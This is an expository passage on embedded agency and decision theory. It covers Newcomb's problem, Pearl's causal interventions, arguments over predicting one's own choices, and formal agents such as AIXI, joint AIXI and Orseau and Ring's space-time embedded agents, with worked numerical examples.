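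On this view, the dispute over Newcomb's problem is about what the imaginary experiment should vary. If we vary only the act, taking both boxes wins, as two-boxers argue. If we vary the agent's decision theory before the predictor examines the agent, agents whose theories recommend one box earn far more money. Greene also makes the fairness condition more exact by requiring that the rule for paying agents make no essential reference to the theory they use. We learn nothing about causal decision theory from a demon who kills its adherents, just as we learn nothing about a flu treatment if someone poisons all the patients who received it. Newcomb's predictor pays for a predicted choice of one box, so two-boxers are wrong when they complain, as they sometimes do, that she rewards irrationality as such.

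This gives a principled reason to care about winnings, but it will not persuade Schwarz, who can accept the results of both experiments and hold that only the experiment on acts is relevant to what an agent should choose. Greene grants that people who judge rationality by acts can consistently accept that rational agents end up poorer. Greene's reply also does not support functional decision theory in every case. If the predictor made her prediction before the agent was born, the agent's decision theory could not have caused it. Greene says that an experiment on such a case would test whatever produced the agent, not how rationally the agent decides. Functional decision theory still recommends taking one box, as long as the predictor modelled the agent's decision function.

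## Causal interventions and predicting one's own choice

Under the causal rule, smoking is the better choice in the smoking lesion problem because the rule keeps the rate of the lesion fixed while the choice varies. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a mathematical procedure for such calculations. He meant it for researchers studying something other than themselves, but it led him to the agent/environment division too. Philosophers have also approached the division by asking whether someone still making a decision can predict what she will decide.

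### Seeing and doing

Pearl (2009), in *The Art and Science of Cause and Effect*, uses the example of patients who choose for themselves whether to take a drug. Their social and economic background affects both this choice and their chance of recovery. If wealth stands for background, the causal graph has three arrows, each running from a cause to its effect:

```
wealth → drug
wealth → recovery
drug   → recovery
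```

Suppose there are 1,000 patients, with these invented figures:

| | Number who take the drug | Recover with the drug | Recover without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 rich patients | 400 | 90% | 80% |
| 500 poor patients | 100 | 50% | 40% |

The drug raises everyone's chance of recovery by ten percentage points, but the raw recovery rates make it look much more effective. Of the 500 patients who take it, 360 rich and 50 poor ones recover, which is 82 per cent. Of the 500 who don't, 80 rich and 160 poor ones recover, which is 48 per cent. Most of this 34-point gap arises because the patients who take the drug are mostly rich.

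To work out what would happen if a doctor gave everyone the drug, Pearl deletes the arrow from wealth to drug, because wealth no longer affects who takes it. The rest of the graph stays the same, so half the patients are still rich, and the recovery rate would be 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 50 = 70 per cent. If the doctor gave nobody the drug, it would be 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 40 = 60 per cent.

Pearl writes do(d) for setting a variable to the value d, to distinguish this from merely seeing that it has that value. With w for wealth, d for taking the drug and r for recovery, the two calculations are:

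- Seeing: P(r | d) = Σ P(w | d) × P(r | w, d)
- Doing: P(r | do(d)) = Σ P(w) × P(r | w, d)

Each sum runs over the levels of wealth. Before the intervention, the probability of any combination of the three variables is P(w) × P(d | w) × P(r | w, d), where each factor is the probability of one variable given its direct causes. Deleting the arrows into a variable removes that variable's factor and leaves the others unchanged. A randomised trial physically removes the influence of wealth on who takes the drug by assigning the drug with a coin toss.

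### Which equation to delete

A graph contains information that a set of equations lacks. In another of Pearl's examples, one component of a circuit doubles its input X to give Y (Y = 2X), and a second adds 1 to Y to give Z (Z = Y + 1). If an engineer holds Y at 0, the first component no longer controls Y, so we replace the first equation with Y = 0 and find that Z = 1.

But the same equations describe a circuit in which Z determines Y and Y determines X. To hold Y at 0 in that circuit, we must replace the second equation, so X becomes 0 and nothing follows about Z. We can't tell from the algebra alone which of the two is "the equation for Y".

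An outsider who turns the closed program U() into the function U(a) performs the same surgery as Pearl's procedure. That procedure therefore gives an exact meaning to the counterfactual that the agent with the spurious proof got wrong, provided someone has specified the agent's action as the variable to set. In Newcomb's problem, people disagree about which variable to set.

Recognising an intervention also takes prior knowledge. Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2024), in *A phenomenological account for causality in terms of elementary actions*, point out a circularity. To know whether an action is an intervention on a variable, we must know whether it affects everything else only through that variable, which already requires a causal model. They propose defining causal relations in terms of elementary actions instead, but an embedded agent would still have to find out which elementary actions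 it has.

### The whole universe in the model

Bertrand Russell argued in 1913 that the advanced sciences have no use for the word "cause". We say that force causes acceleration, but Newton's equation f = ma can be solved for either one. Pearl answers that "A causes B" and "B causes A" refer to two different models, the first with the equation for A removed and the second with the equation for B removed.

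Pearl then imagines Russell asking how there can be two models of the world when all the equations of physics together make only one. Pearl concedes that if we put the entire universe in the model, "causality disappears because interventions disappear", since the manipulator is no longer distinct from what she manipulates. But scientists usually study only a piece of the universe, treat the rest as background and summarise its influence as boundary conditions. An intervention is then a change that comes from outside that piece.

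Pearl illustrates this with a drawing by Descartes of a hand, an eye and an object. The system as a whole is just particles obeying symmetric equations. If we carve out the part with the object, the hand's movement causes a ray of light to change its angle, but if we carve out the part with the brain, the ray of light causes the hand to move. Pearl concludes that the direction of causation depends on how we carve up the universe.

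Demski and Garrabrant's argument about the hole also starts from the observation that a complete description of the world contains no alternatives until someone divides it. Pearl lists what must be added to the equations: a distinction between what is in the model and what is outside it, the assumption that each equation describes an independent mechanism, and the rule that an intervention replaces a mechanism. An outside description of a decision problem likewise specifies which part may be replaced and what stays fixed when it is replaced.

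Pearl accepts the carving because every scientific investigation involves it and there would be no causes to investigate without it. It is harmless in the medical example because the doctor really is separate from her patients and can run a trial to check the predicted 70 and 60 per cent. If she had left wealth out of the graph and expected 82 and 48 per cent, the trial would reveal her mistake. An embedded agent has a harder task because the piece it needs to study includes the agent itself.

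Pearl's example of taxation comes closer to this situation. In the past, governments raised and lowered taxes in response to economic conditions, so an economist who builds a model from past data must include arrows from those conditions to taxes. When an official considers a new tax rate, the economist should delete these arrows to compare rates under the same conditions. The economist therefore models taxes as an effect of economic conditions when learning from the data, but as set from outside the model when the official is choosing.

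An embedded agent could treat its own past and present actions in the same way. It would need to know which arrows lead into its action and to assume that deleting them leaves the rest of the world unchanged. If it also knows its own code and data, the altered model describes a world in which that code returns an output that the code cannot return.

### Betting on one's own act

The formula for an intervention doesn't include how likely the patient was to take the drug. An agent who applies it to her own choice can therefore calculate what each act would lead to without estimating how likely she is to perform it. In *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, Spohn (1977) held that no adequate model of a decision should contain probabilities for the acts. The agent chooses the act she likes best, however probable it is, so these probabilities would not affect her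 choice.

Isaac Levi defended a similar view under the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction". Other people can assign probabilities to what the agent will do, and she can assign them to her own future choices, but not to the choice she is making now.

Both philosophers support this with an argument about bets. A common way to measure how strongly someone believes something is to ask what she would pay for a bet on it. Someone who would pay up to 70 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it rains has a probability of 0.7 for rain. Suppose a diner is choosing between a glass of red wine, worth $6 to her, and a glass of white, worth $4. Before she orders, we offer her a bet that she will order white. The table shows what she would end up with.

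| Bet on white | White, with the bet | Red, with the bet | Red, no bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns $10, costs $7 | $7.00 | −$1.00 | $6.00 |
| Returns $1, costs 10 cents | $4.90 | $5.90 | $6.00 |

She accepts the first bet and orders white, but refuses the second and orders red. If these were bets on the weather, accepting the first would show that she gave the event a probability of at least 0.7, and refusing the second would show that she gave it at most 0.1. But the diner is consistent, because she prefers red by $2, so a $3 profit is enough to change her order and a 90-cent profit is not. As Spohn argued, her willingness to bet on her own act depends on how much she stands to gain, not on the odds.

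Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, considers a bet on the option the agent prefers. If a bet returns $1 when the diner orders red, she should pay any price below $1, since she can order red and collect. So if the price measures her belief, she is certain that she will order red. But Levi holds that people can deliberate only among options they think they might choose. Red would then be her only option, and a rule to choose the best option would exclude nothing. The same would be true of every decision, a result Levi calls "death to any non trivial account of rational choice".

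Levi allows an agent to assign probabilities to her own acts, provided she doesn't use them to calculate the value of bets and other options. He doesn't claim that assigning them is contradictory, but he thinks they are worthless without this use.

### Whether the bets measure belief

Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?*, replied that a bet on one's own act can change how likely the act is. This shows that betting is a poor way to measure the act's probability, but not that the act has no probability. Hájek gives an example in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* of being highly confident of falling asleep tonight, but expecting to lie awake at 5 a.m. if somebody offered a million dollars for falling asleep.

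Rabinowicz also objected that the diner might doubt whether she will order red once she has taken the bet, and so wouldn't pay nearly $1 for it. Levi answered that this changes the example, in which "take the bet and order red" is a single option under her control. Levi is right about the example, but then the price she would pay reflects what she controls and prefers, and it is no longer clear why it should measure what she believes.

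Hájek also rejects other steps of Levi's argument. A rational agent doesn't have to be certain that she will choose rationally. Even if she is certain of this, she may still be working out which option is best. And when she is certain she will order red, she is still able to order white, so white remains available in the ordinary sense.

Hájek adds that a ban on assigning probabilities to one's own acts would also rule out probabilities for other events. Suppose a man is choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and believes that his wife will worry if and only if he chooses Iraq. He cannot assign a probability to her worrying without assigning the same one to his choosing Iraq. The ban would also prevent an agent from assigning a probability to the choice of a twin who will choose as she does.

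Levi accepts a consequence of this kind for Newcomb's problem. Suppose we know only that agents take one box 99 per cent of the time when the predictor expects it and 1 per cent of the time when she does not. The probability that an agent who takes one box gets the million then depends on how often the predictor expects one box. If she expects it half the time, the probability is 99 per cent. If she expects it one time in ten, the probability is 0.099/0.108, or about 92 per cent. But how often she expects one box also determines how likely the agent is to take it, which is 50 per cent in the first case and 10.8 per cent in the second. Levi concludes that this is not a proper decision problem. His conclusion does not seem to apply if the problem states how likely each prediction is given each choice, because he allows probabilities conditional on an act.

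### Beliefs that make themselves true

The version of causal decision theory in Joyce (2009), *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, values an act A by the formula U(A) = Σ P(K) × u(A, K), where each K is a hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend on what she does. The probability of A does not appear in the formula, but Hájek points out that it can still affect P(K) if the agent thinks some of these hypotheses are correlated with her act.

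James Joyce nevertheless defends act probabilities. According to Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, he agrees with Spohn that these probabilities play no part in justifying a choice. It is always a fallacy to reason "I am likely to do this, so I should." But Joyce thinks an agent needs beliefs about how likely she is to act in a given way to understand how her decisions cause her acts.

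In Joyce's account, an agent's belief about what she is deciding makes itself true. As the red wine comes to look better to a diner, she grows more confident that she is deciding on red, and once she is certain, she has normally made her decision. Her growing confidence is itself evidence that she will order red, though forming beliefs about the weather this way would be wishful thinking. She may therefore ignore her earlier evidence about what she tends to order. In support, Joyce cites Pearl, who wrote that actions by definition make such evidence irrelevant to the decision at hand. In Pearl's graphs, ignoring this evidence amounts to deleting the arrows into one's own act.

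Liu and Price argue that Joyce and Levi disagree mostly about words, because Joyce counts an intention that is still forming as a kind of belief and Levi does not. Neither Joyce nor Levi thinks a deliberating agent can settle what she will do by studying evidence about herself.

Liu and Price (2019) defend this shared view in *Heart of DARCness*. They first answer the objection that it leaves gaps in the agent's beliefs. Suppose a detective is 75 per cent confident that the butler did it, finds new evidence at lunch and spends the afternoon thinking it over. It would be misleading to report her confidence that afternoon as 75 per cent, and she doesn't have a new figure yet. An agent who is deciding what to do is also in the middle of changing her mind, so a gap in her beliefs is not unusual.

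Liu and Price's deeper explanation relies on what the philosopher Richard Moran calls *transparency*. If someone asks me whether I believe it is raining, I think about the weather, not my state of mind. Similarly, if someone asks what I am going to do now, I think about what I have reason to do. Liu and Price imagine a landlady who asks whether her guest will have toast and whether the guest expects to order toast today. For the guest, the second question amounts to the first.

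Liu and Price admit that an assistant on the guest's phone could predict her order while she is still deciding. If we count the guest and her phone together as one agent, that agent has a probability for its own act. Liu and Price exclude the phone because it does not share responsibility for her decision. Their defence therefore depends on where we draw the boundary of the agent, and anyone modelling a machine that predicts itself must decide whether the predicting part belongs to the agent that deliberates.

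Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, argues that even a single person can predict and decide at the same time. Suppose your best friend is confident that you will adopt a child, and you trust her judgement. You then believe that you will adopt, but you haven't decided to, because you don't yet see the reasons the way she expects you to. As you come to see them that way, you don't need to set her prediction aside, and you are more likely to think how well she knows you.

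Hieronymi distinguishes being certain of an outcome from being unable to affect it. Someone with a gene that carries a 30 per cent chance of a fatal illness may be unable to do anything about it, in which case there is nothing to decide even though the outcome is uncertain. The adoption still depends on your decision, even though it is certain. On this view, a decision requires an outcome that depends on it, but that outcome need not be in doubt.

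In Hieronymi's examples, people predict actions that they also have good reason to take. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers the claim that nobody can always predict a free agent, even with full information about the agent and its situation. For instance, an agent that does the opposite of whatever it expects itself to do cannot correctly predict its choice while making it.

### Alternatives for an agent that can predict itself

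If Spohn and Levi are right, a deliberating agent must leave its own act out of its model of the world. Savage's table already meets this requirement, since it assigns probabilities only to states. An embedded agent would find the requirement much harder to meet, because if it knows its code and data, it must avoid working out what they imply about its act. Hájek's argument implies that it must also suspend judgement about its copies, its predictors and anything else it expects to vary with its choice.

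Leaving the act out of the agent's probabilities also does not tell the agent what each alternative would lead to. The philosopher Frank Ramsey suggested in 1929 that one can have a degree of belief in a result given an act without having one in the act itself. This avoids the 0/0 problem, but the agent then has to get its conditional probabilities from somewhere else.

If Spohn and Levi are wrong, the agent may predict its act and still choose, but it needs an account of the alternatives that doesn't depend on the prediction. A person who is sure she will adopt can still think sensibly about what her life would be like if she didn't, whereas the agent with the spurious proof can't think sensibly about what would happen if it took the $10. Pearl's surgery would give it a better answer, but only after someone had drawn the causal graph and marked which node is the agent's action.

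## AIXI with its own actions treated as part of the world

AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised learning agent, considers every computable world at once and learns from experience which one it faces, so nobody needs to draw a causal graph for it. But each of those worlds takes AIXI's actions as an input. Researchers have since studied similar agents that must predict their own actions along with everything else.

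### How AIXI chooses

*One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) defines AIXI as an agent that chooses its actions to maximize its total reward over a fixed number of cycles, m. In each cycle it takes an action, such as moving a limb, and then receives a *percept*, made up of an observation, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward. In chess, the reward might be 1 for winning, −1 for losing and 0 at all other times.

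AIXI does not know its environment, so it considers every program that takes a sequence of actions as input and produces a sequence of percepts. A program of length ℓ bits starts with weight 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, so each extra bit halves the weight and simple explanations count for more. AIXI discards a program once its output conflicts with a percept that AIXI has received. This method of prediction comes from Ray Solomonoff, who proposed in 1964 to predict a sequence by mixing all its computable explanations. With a for actions, e for percepts, r for rewards and q for programs, AIXI's action in cycle k is:

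```
argmax   Σ    max    Σ    ...   max   Σ    (r_k + ... + r_m) × W
 a_k    e_k  a_k+1  e_k+1       a_m  e_m

W = the sum of 2^(−length of q) over all programs q
    that turn actions a_1 ... a_m into percepts e_1 ... e_m
```

Each Σ averages over the percepts that might come next, and each max picks the best action at that point. They alternate because AIXI sees each percept before it chooses its next action.

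Suppose AIXI has two cycles left, faces a machine with a left and a right button, and has ruled out all but two programs. In the 3-bit program, pressing left always gives a reward of 1 and pressing right gives 0. In the 5-bit program, the rewards are reversed. (Real programs would be longer, but only the difference in length affects the probabilities.) The programs have weights 1/8 and 1/32, so their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. If AIXI presses left first, it has a 0.8 chance of getting 1 in both cycles. Otherwise it gets 0, learns that the right button gives the reward, and gets 1 in the last cycle. The expected total reward is therefore 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8 for pressing left first and 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 for pressing right first.

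No computer can run AIXI, so Hutter calls it a theory more than an algorithm. But an approximation of it has learned games such as tic-tac-toe and Pac-Man by trial and error, without knowing the rules beforehand.

### Actions as inputs

In Hutter's formula, actions appear only as inputs to q. The two programs for the machine differ in what the left button does, but neither assigns a probability to AIXI pressing it. Each program describes the world without the agent, whose actions must be supplied from outside. AIXI is uncertain which function from actions to percepts it faces, but it is certain that it faces some such function. Hutter chose for it which part of the world can be replaced (the sequence of actions) and which stays fixed (q).

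AIXI learns nothing from pressing a button until the machine responds. Every program accepts either button as input, so the press alone changes no program's weight. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, remarks that for AIXI, deliberation crowds out prediction, a slogan Levi used for human agents.

AIXI can still learn about its body. Hutter imagines a humanoid robot with AIXI for a brain and a reward that depends partly on its battery level. This robot could learn what drains the battery. But AIXI has no way to represent interference with its choices. Wyeth describes a robot, suggested by Samuel Alexander, that cleans up the site of a nuclear disaster. Radiation in some rooms flips bits in the robot's hardware and makes it misbehave. Wyeth argues that AIXI would keep going back into these rooms, planning each time to behave properly, because it plans its future actions instead of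 predicting them. Wyeth and Hutter designed a variant that recalculates at every step which actions it really took, so it can treat the interference as part of the environment.

Nate Soares, a critic of AIXI at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave another example. A box holds ten prizes and allows each agent to take one, but an agent that completes a very long computation can crack the box open and take them all. If a thermometer in the box detects too much heat from the agent, the box destroys the prizes. Soares argued that AIXI is not equipped for this problem because it does not model its thinking as running on hardware. Wyeth replies that a real approximation of AIXI would learn which computations heat it up, provided it controlled what its hardware computes. Wyeth adds that the details depend on where we draw the boundary around the part we treat as the approximation.

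AIXI also considers only computable worlds, although it is not computable itself. Hutter describes it as *limit-computable*, which means that a program could make a series of guesses at AIXI's next action and eventually settle on the right one, but we could never be sure that it had settled. A world that contains AIXI is therefore not among AIXI's hypotheses. This need not matter while the actions are inputs, since the percepts may still depend on them in a computable way. It becomes a problem when AIXI has to predict its actions too, because Solomonoff's guarantee that the predictions become accurate holds only if a computable process generates the whole sequence of actions and percepts.

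### A sequential agent with a hidden state

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, took a first step towards putting such an agent inside its environment. Their environment has a hidden state that may influence both the agent's actions and its percepts, and that contains facts about the agent that the agent cannot observe. The agent's model assigns probabilities to the hidden state, the percepts and the agent's own actions. An action can therefore be both a means to an end and evidence about the hidden state. In one of their examples, looking at pictures of cats is a way to procrastinate and also a sign that the air in the room is bad.

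For a single decision, the evidential rule predicts the next percept with Pearl's formula for seeing, and the causal rule uses his formula for doing, with the hidden state replacing wealth. Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a variant of the smoking lesion problem. Half of all agents carry a parasite that makes them fond of cats. Carriers pet a kitten with probability 0.8 and healthy agents with probability 0.2. Petting the kitten is worth 1, and having the parasite is worth −10. The evidential value of petting is 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7, against 0.2 × (−10) = −2 for not petting, so the evidential agent does not pet the kitten. The causal values are 0.5 × (−9) + 0.5 × 1 = −4 for petting and 0.5 × (−10) = −5 for not petting, so the causal agent pets it.

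Over several steps, the value of a policy is the expected utility of the next percept plus the value of what follows. The evidential rule then has two versions. An *action-evidential* agent treats only its next action as evidence about the next percept, while a *policy-evidential* agent treats all its planned actions as evidence. Everitt and colleagues prove that the causal rule has only one version, because interventions on later actions provide no evidence about an earlier percept.

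The three values come apart if an agent in Newcomb's problem may first look into the opaque box. With a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time, and an even chance beforehand that the box is full, Everitt and colleagues get these figures:

| Policy | Action-evidential value | Policy-evidential value | Causal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look, then take one box | $500,000 | $990,000 | $500,000 |
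| Look, then take both | $501,000 | $11,000 | $501,000 |
| Don't look, take one box | $990,000 | $990,000 | $500,000 |
| Don't look, take both | $11,000 | $11,000 | $501,000 |

In the first row, the action-evidential agent expects to find the million half the time, because looking is not evidence about what is in the box. The policy-evidential agent treats its plan to take one box, whatever it sees, as evidence that the box is full. But it could not keep to that plan, because once it had seen the contents, its choice would no longer be evidence about them, and it would take both boxes. Everitt and colleagues consider only policies that the agent would still want to follow when the time came, so both evidential agents refuse to look and take one box. The causal agent takes both boxes and does not care whether it looks.

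The modeller still decides what belongs to the hidden state and what counts as chance in the environment. Suppose the modeller of the kitten problem merges "infected" and "healthy" into one hidden state but keeps the probability of every action and percept the same. The evidential agent chooses as before, but the causal agent now treats the link between petting and illness as an effect of petting, so it stops petting the kitten. Everitt and colleagues know of no general principle for deciding what belongs to the hidden state.

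Everitt and colleagues also grant that their agents are not fully part of their worlds. An agent's model must give every action a nonzero probability, even though the agent's policy is deterministic, and the model ignores the logical connection between an agent and an opponent that runs the same code. Everitt and colleagues also assume that the model is already accurate in every way that matters to the agent, so the agent does not have to learn it.

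### Joint AIXI

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study *Joint AIXI*, an agent that applies Solomonoff's method to the entire history, so each of its hypotheses gives probabilities for its actions as well as its percepts. It calculates the probability of a percept after an action by dividing the probability of the history followed by both by the probability of the history followed by the action alone. It then plans as AIXI does, alternating max over actions with Σ over percepts. This is the most direct way to turn AIXI into an embedded agent. Researchers had usually assumed that it would fail, but Wyeth and Hutter found no detailed analysis of it.

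The weight of a hypothesis now depends on how well it predicted the agent's own actions, including the action under consideration. In the example of the two buttons, suppose the agent has a 0.2 chance of pressing left under the hypothesis that the left button pays, and a 0.8 chance under the other hypothesis. When joint AIXI considers pressing left, it multiplies the old weights by these chances and gets 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The probability that the left button pays falls from 0.8 to 0.5 before joint AIXI acts, whereas for AIXI it would stay at 0.8. Wyeth and Hutter describe this as a kind of action-evidential decision theory.

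Such a shift can be sensible, and Wyeth expects it to help an agent that plays against copies of itself, as in the twin prisoner's dilemma. But a hypothesis may also gain weight by describing the agent's habits well, even if it is wrong about parts of the world the agent has not yet tested.

### Failing to learn an echo

Wyeth and Hutter test joint AIXI in a very simple environment. In each cycle the agent outputs 0 or 1, and the environment returns that digit as the reward. AIXI is certain to learn this. If the program that echoes the agent's output has a weight of 1/1,000 in AIXI's mixture, the probability that AIXI assigns to all the echoes so far can never fall below 1/1,000. Each time AIXI gives the next echo a probability of one half or less, that overall probability at least halves, so this can happen at most nine times.

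Joint AIXI has no such lower bound. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some infinite sequences of actions, the probability it assigns to the echoes goes to zero. However many echoes it has received, in some later cycles the probability it assigns to the next one is below 1 by at least some fixed amount.

The proof relies on Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*. Some programs in Solomonoff's mixture stop producing output, so the mixture always leaves some probability for the sequence to end. Lattimore and colleagues construct a sequence that exploits this:

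1. Fix a tiny threshold and compute better and better approximations of the mixture from below.
2. Whenever they give one possible next digit more than the threshold, add the other digit to the sequence.
3. This must stop, because each such step uses up some of the mixture's probability. At that point neither digit has more than the threshold.
4. The string as a whole is far more probable than that, because a short program can generate it from the threshold. So the mixture puts nearly all the remaining probability on the sequence ending.

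They join infinitely many such strings and write every digit twice, so the second digit of each pair repeats the first. At some of these repeated digits, a substantial share of the probability is still on the sequence ending.

The predictor thus errs by assigning probability to the sequence ending rather than to a wrong digit. Lattimore and colleagues note that the probability of the correct digit always stays above some positive constant, so the mixture can still be used for guessing. How much the error would distort an agent's decisions depends on how the agent treats the missing probability. Wyeth and Hutter's later *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes two interpretations, that the interaction ends and that the agent does not know what comes next, and each leads to a different way of valuing actions.

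*Normalising* the mixture, which means dividing the probabilities of the possible next digits by their sum, removes the problem in this case because it leaves no probability for an ending. If the correct digit has probability 0.30, the wrong one 0.01 and an ending 0.69, the correct digit rises to 0.30/0.31, or about 0.97. Wyeth and Hutter show that with this change, the probability of the correct percept converges to 1 in any deterministic environment of the kind AIXI considers, whatever actions the agent takes. Lattimore and colleagues left open whether anything similar holds for patterns with a random element, and Wyeth and Hutter think it unlikely. The theorem also gives no limit on how long the learning takes, whereas AIXI's predictions are known to converge fast.

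### Actions that the agent picks itself

Wyeth and Hutter's negative theorem assumes that an adversary picks joint AIXI's actions. They make this assumption because the process that actually produces the actions is harder to compute than any of joint AIXI's hypotheses, which makes it difficult to guarantee anything about the actions. The theorem therefore does not establish that joint AIXI fails. Wyeth and Hutter point out that it may never produce one of the bad sequences, and they leave open whether it learns to behave well in reasonable environments when it chooses for itself.

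Joint AIXI may do well in the echo environment. An agent that always outputs 1 gets the largest possible reward, and its history consists entirely of 1s. A very short program generates that history, so Solomonoff's original guarantee applies, and joint AIXI would become confident of the next echo without any normalising. It could run into difficulty only if it chose actions in a pattern that no program can reproduce. However, the guarantee covers only what actually happens, so it does not ensure that an agent that always outputs 1 has the right beliefs about what would follow a 0. The agent in the five-and-ten problem went wrong on this kind of question.

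Later work has mostly changed the agent instead of settling how joint AIXI behaves. Wyeth now calls Solomonoff induction on the whole sequence "a worse theory of intelligence" than AIXI, and prefers to give the agent a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that lets it have a correct hypothesis about itself. In *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, Suwandi (2026) uses Wyeth and Hutter's result to warn about models trained on whole transcripts. Such a model learns to predict actions and responses together, which alone does not show that it predicts responses as reliably as a mixture of environments would. Suwandi's theorems keep the agent's policy separate from the model of the responses.

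### Keeping actions out of the evidence

Wyeth and Hutter briefly mention another way to use the joint hypotheses. Each hypothesis still describes actions and percepts together, but the agent adjusts the hypothesis's weight only according to how well it predicted the percepts. Up to a constant factor, the resulting mixture gives every series of percepts at least as much probability as both AIXI's mixture and joint AIXI's do. The probability it gives a series of echoes therefore cannot fall to zero.

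Ortega (2026), in *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation*, builds an agent on the same principle. Ortega imagines two programs that agree completely about how the world responds to every action but differ about which actions will occur. If the agent counted its own actions as evidence, its beliefs would drift towards whichever program better predicted them. The drift would not affect the agent's predictions of percepts, since the programs agree about those, but it would affect its actions. Rather than maximise reward, the agent picks a program at random, with probability proportional to that program's current weight, and takes an action that the program generates. An accidental run of similar actions would therefore make more of the same likely, although the agent had learned nothing about the world.

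Ortega therefore treats the agent's actions as interventions in Pearl's sense, which leave the weights unchanged. Each hypothesis generates a single stream of symbols, with no boundary between agent and world. Ortega imposes that boundary from outside, with an interface that determines who writes the next symbol and a rule that only the world's symbols count as evidence. The agent can form its hypotheses without knowing where the boundary lies, but it cannot update them until someone has marked which symbols are its own.

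## An agent as part of a computed universe

Ortega's agent still needs an interface to mark which symbols are its own. We can also imagine a universe that has no such interface and is just one computation. The agent is some of the bits in that computation, and the same rules update those bits and all the others.

Conway's Game of Life is a simple universe of this kind. It is an endless grid of square cells, each live or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. People have built working computers out of live cells, so a large enough pattern could run any program, including an agent. But the rules don't distinguish the agent's cells from the cells around it.

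### Moving the agent inside

Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, start with an agent like AIXI and move it into its environment in stages:

| Stage | Where the agent's code and memory are | What runs the code |
|---|---|---|
| Separate agent | Outside the environment | A separate computer without limits |
| Bounded agent | Outside the environment | A separate computer with limited time and memory |
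| Space-embedded agent | In the environment, which can overwrite them | A separate computer without limits |
| Space-time-embedded agent | In the environment, which can overwrite them | The environment |

The bounded agent combines AIXI with a proposal by the computer scientist Stuart Russell to judge a program by how well it does on a particular machine. At each step, it outputs an action and the program it will run next. A space-embedded agent can only propose its next program, and the environment determines which one it gets. This agent doesn't need separate channels for actions and observations, because the environment can read and write all of its memory. Orseau and Ring note that no such agent can do as well as every other agent in every environment, since for each agent there is an environment that rewards every agent except that one.

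A space-time-embedded agent gets only as much computing time as the environment gives it, and its actions may improve or destroy the machine it runs on. If h is the history so far, its value is:

```
V(h)  =   Σ   ρ(π_t | h) × [ γ_t × u(h, π_t) + V(h, π_t) ]
         π_t

best program  =  argmax  V(π_1),  over programs of at most l bits
                  π_1
```

Here π_t is the content of the agent's part of the universe at time t, and ρ gives the probability that the universe produces that content. The utility function u scores the history between 0 and 1, and γ_t is the weight given to time t.

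In one of Orseau and Ring's examples, the agent starts as a square of cells in Life, and u is 1 as long as a pattern inside the square, the agent's "heart", stays intact. Gliders, which are small patterns that travel across the grid, may hit the heart and destroy it. Suppose only the next three steps count, with equal weight. If a bare heart has a 0.5 chance of surviving each step, its value is (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125)/3, or about 0.29. If a wall of cells raises that chance to 0.9, the value is (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729)/3, or about 0.81. The walled heart is the better program, provided it fits into l bits. A larger square might hold a program that learns where gliders come from and avoids them.

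Only the starting program has a definite boundary. Once the universe is running, the agent may merge with its surroundings, and the heart may move away from its original cells. The symbol π_t then stands for whatever part of the universe is needed to evaluate u, which could be all of it.

### Who places the program

AIXI's formula has a max at every step, whereas Orseau and Ring's has only one, over the agent's initial program π_1, followed by an average over what the universe might do. Demski and Garrabrant therefore object that their formula defines intelligence in terms of a super-intelligent designer who thinks about reality from outside and selects an agent to put into it. In the formula, this designer chooses a program of at most l bits, using a value function V that describes the universe from outside.

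Orseau and Ring agree that "genuine choice" belongs only to the processes that define the initial program, but they add that these processes, such as programmers, are also part of the environment. So nobody has to stand outside the universe. On its own, this answer only moves the problem to the programmer, whose action is also a fact about a universe that contains her.

A better defence is that V is the right score for a programmer to use when filling an empty memory. The score depends on how slowly a program runs, what might tamper with it and what a predictor would infer from reading it. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem examines the program after the programmer installs it, the best program takes one box. In the five-and-ten problem, a program that takes the $10 scores higher than one that takes the $5, whatever either of them has proved. Orseau and Ring say that their framework "circumvents"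 self-reference in this way, because the best program will deal with self-reference exactly as far as doing so raises its score.

This gives the programmer a standard of success, but it doesn't tell her or the program how to meet it. Demski and Garrabrant want a theory of how an agent in the program's position should form its beliefs. In a working paper whose abstract appears in MIRI's *New paper* (2014), Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares found that such an agent still faces problems of self-reference. They consider Orseau and Ring's framework a better fit for the real world than the usual one. But in their own model, which uses formal logic, an agent that can modify itself and treats its future versions as ordinary parts of the environment may reason incorrectly and put off an important task forever.

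The model seems to Wyeth and Hutter to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little. Their doubt is supported by the case where u counts the live cells in the whole grid. The best program may then be a pattern that keeps growing, with nothing in it that anyone would call a belief or a plan.

Orseau and Ring could answer that a definition meant for every universe should leave ρ and u open, and that the interesting content comes from filling them in. They admit that we "greatly lack insight" into ρ, which for us is the universe we live in, and that hiding the exchange of actions and observations makes it harder to reason about what an agent does. But their framework lets us ask where an agent's boundary lies and what it means for an agent to die, though it does not answer either question.

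### Getting actions and observations back

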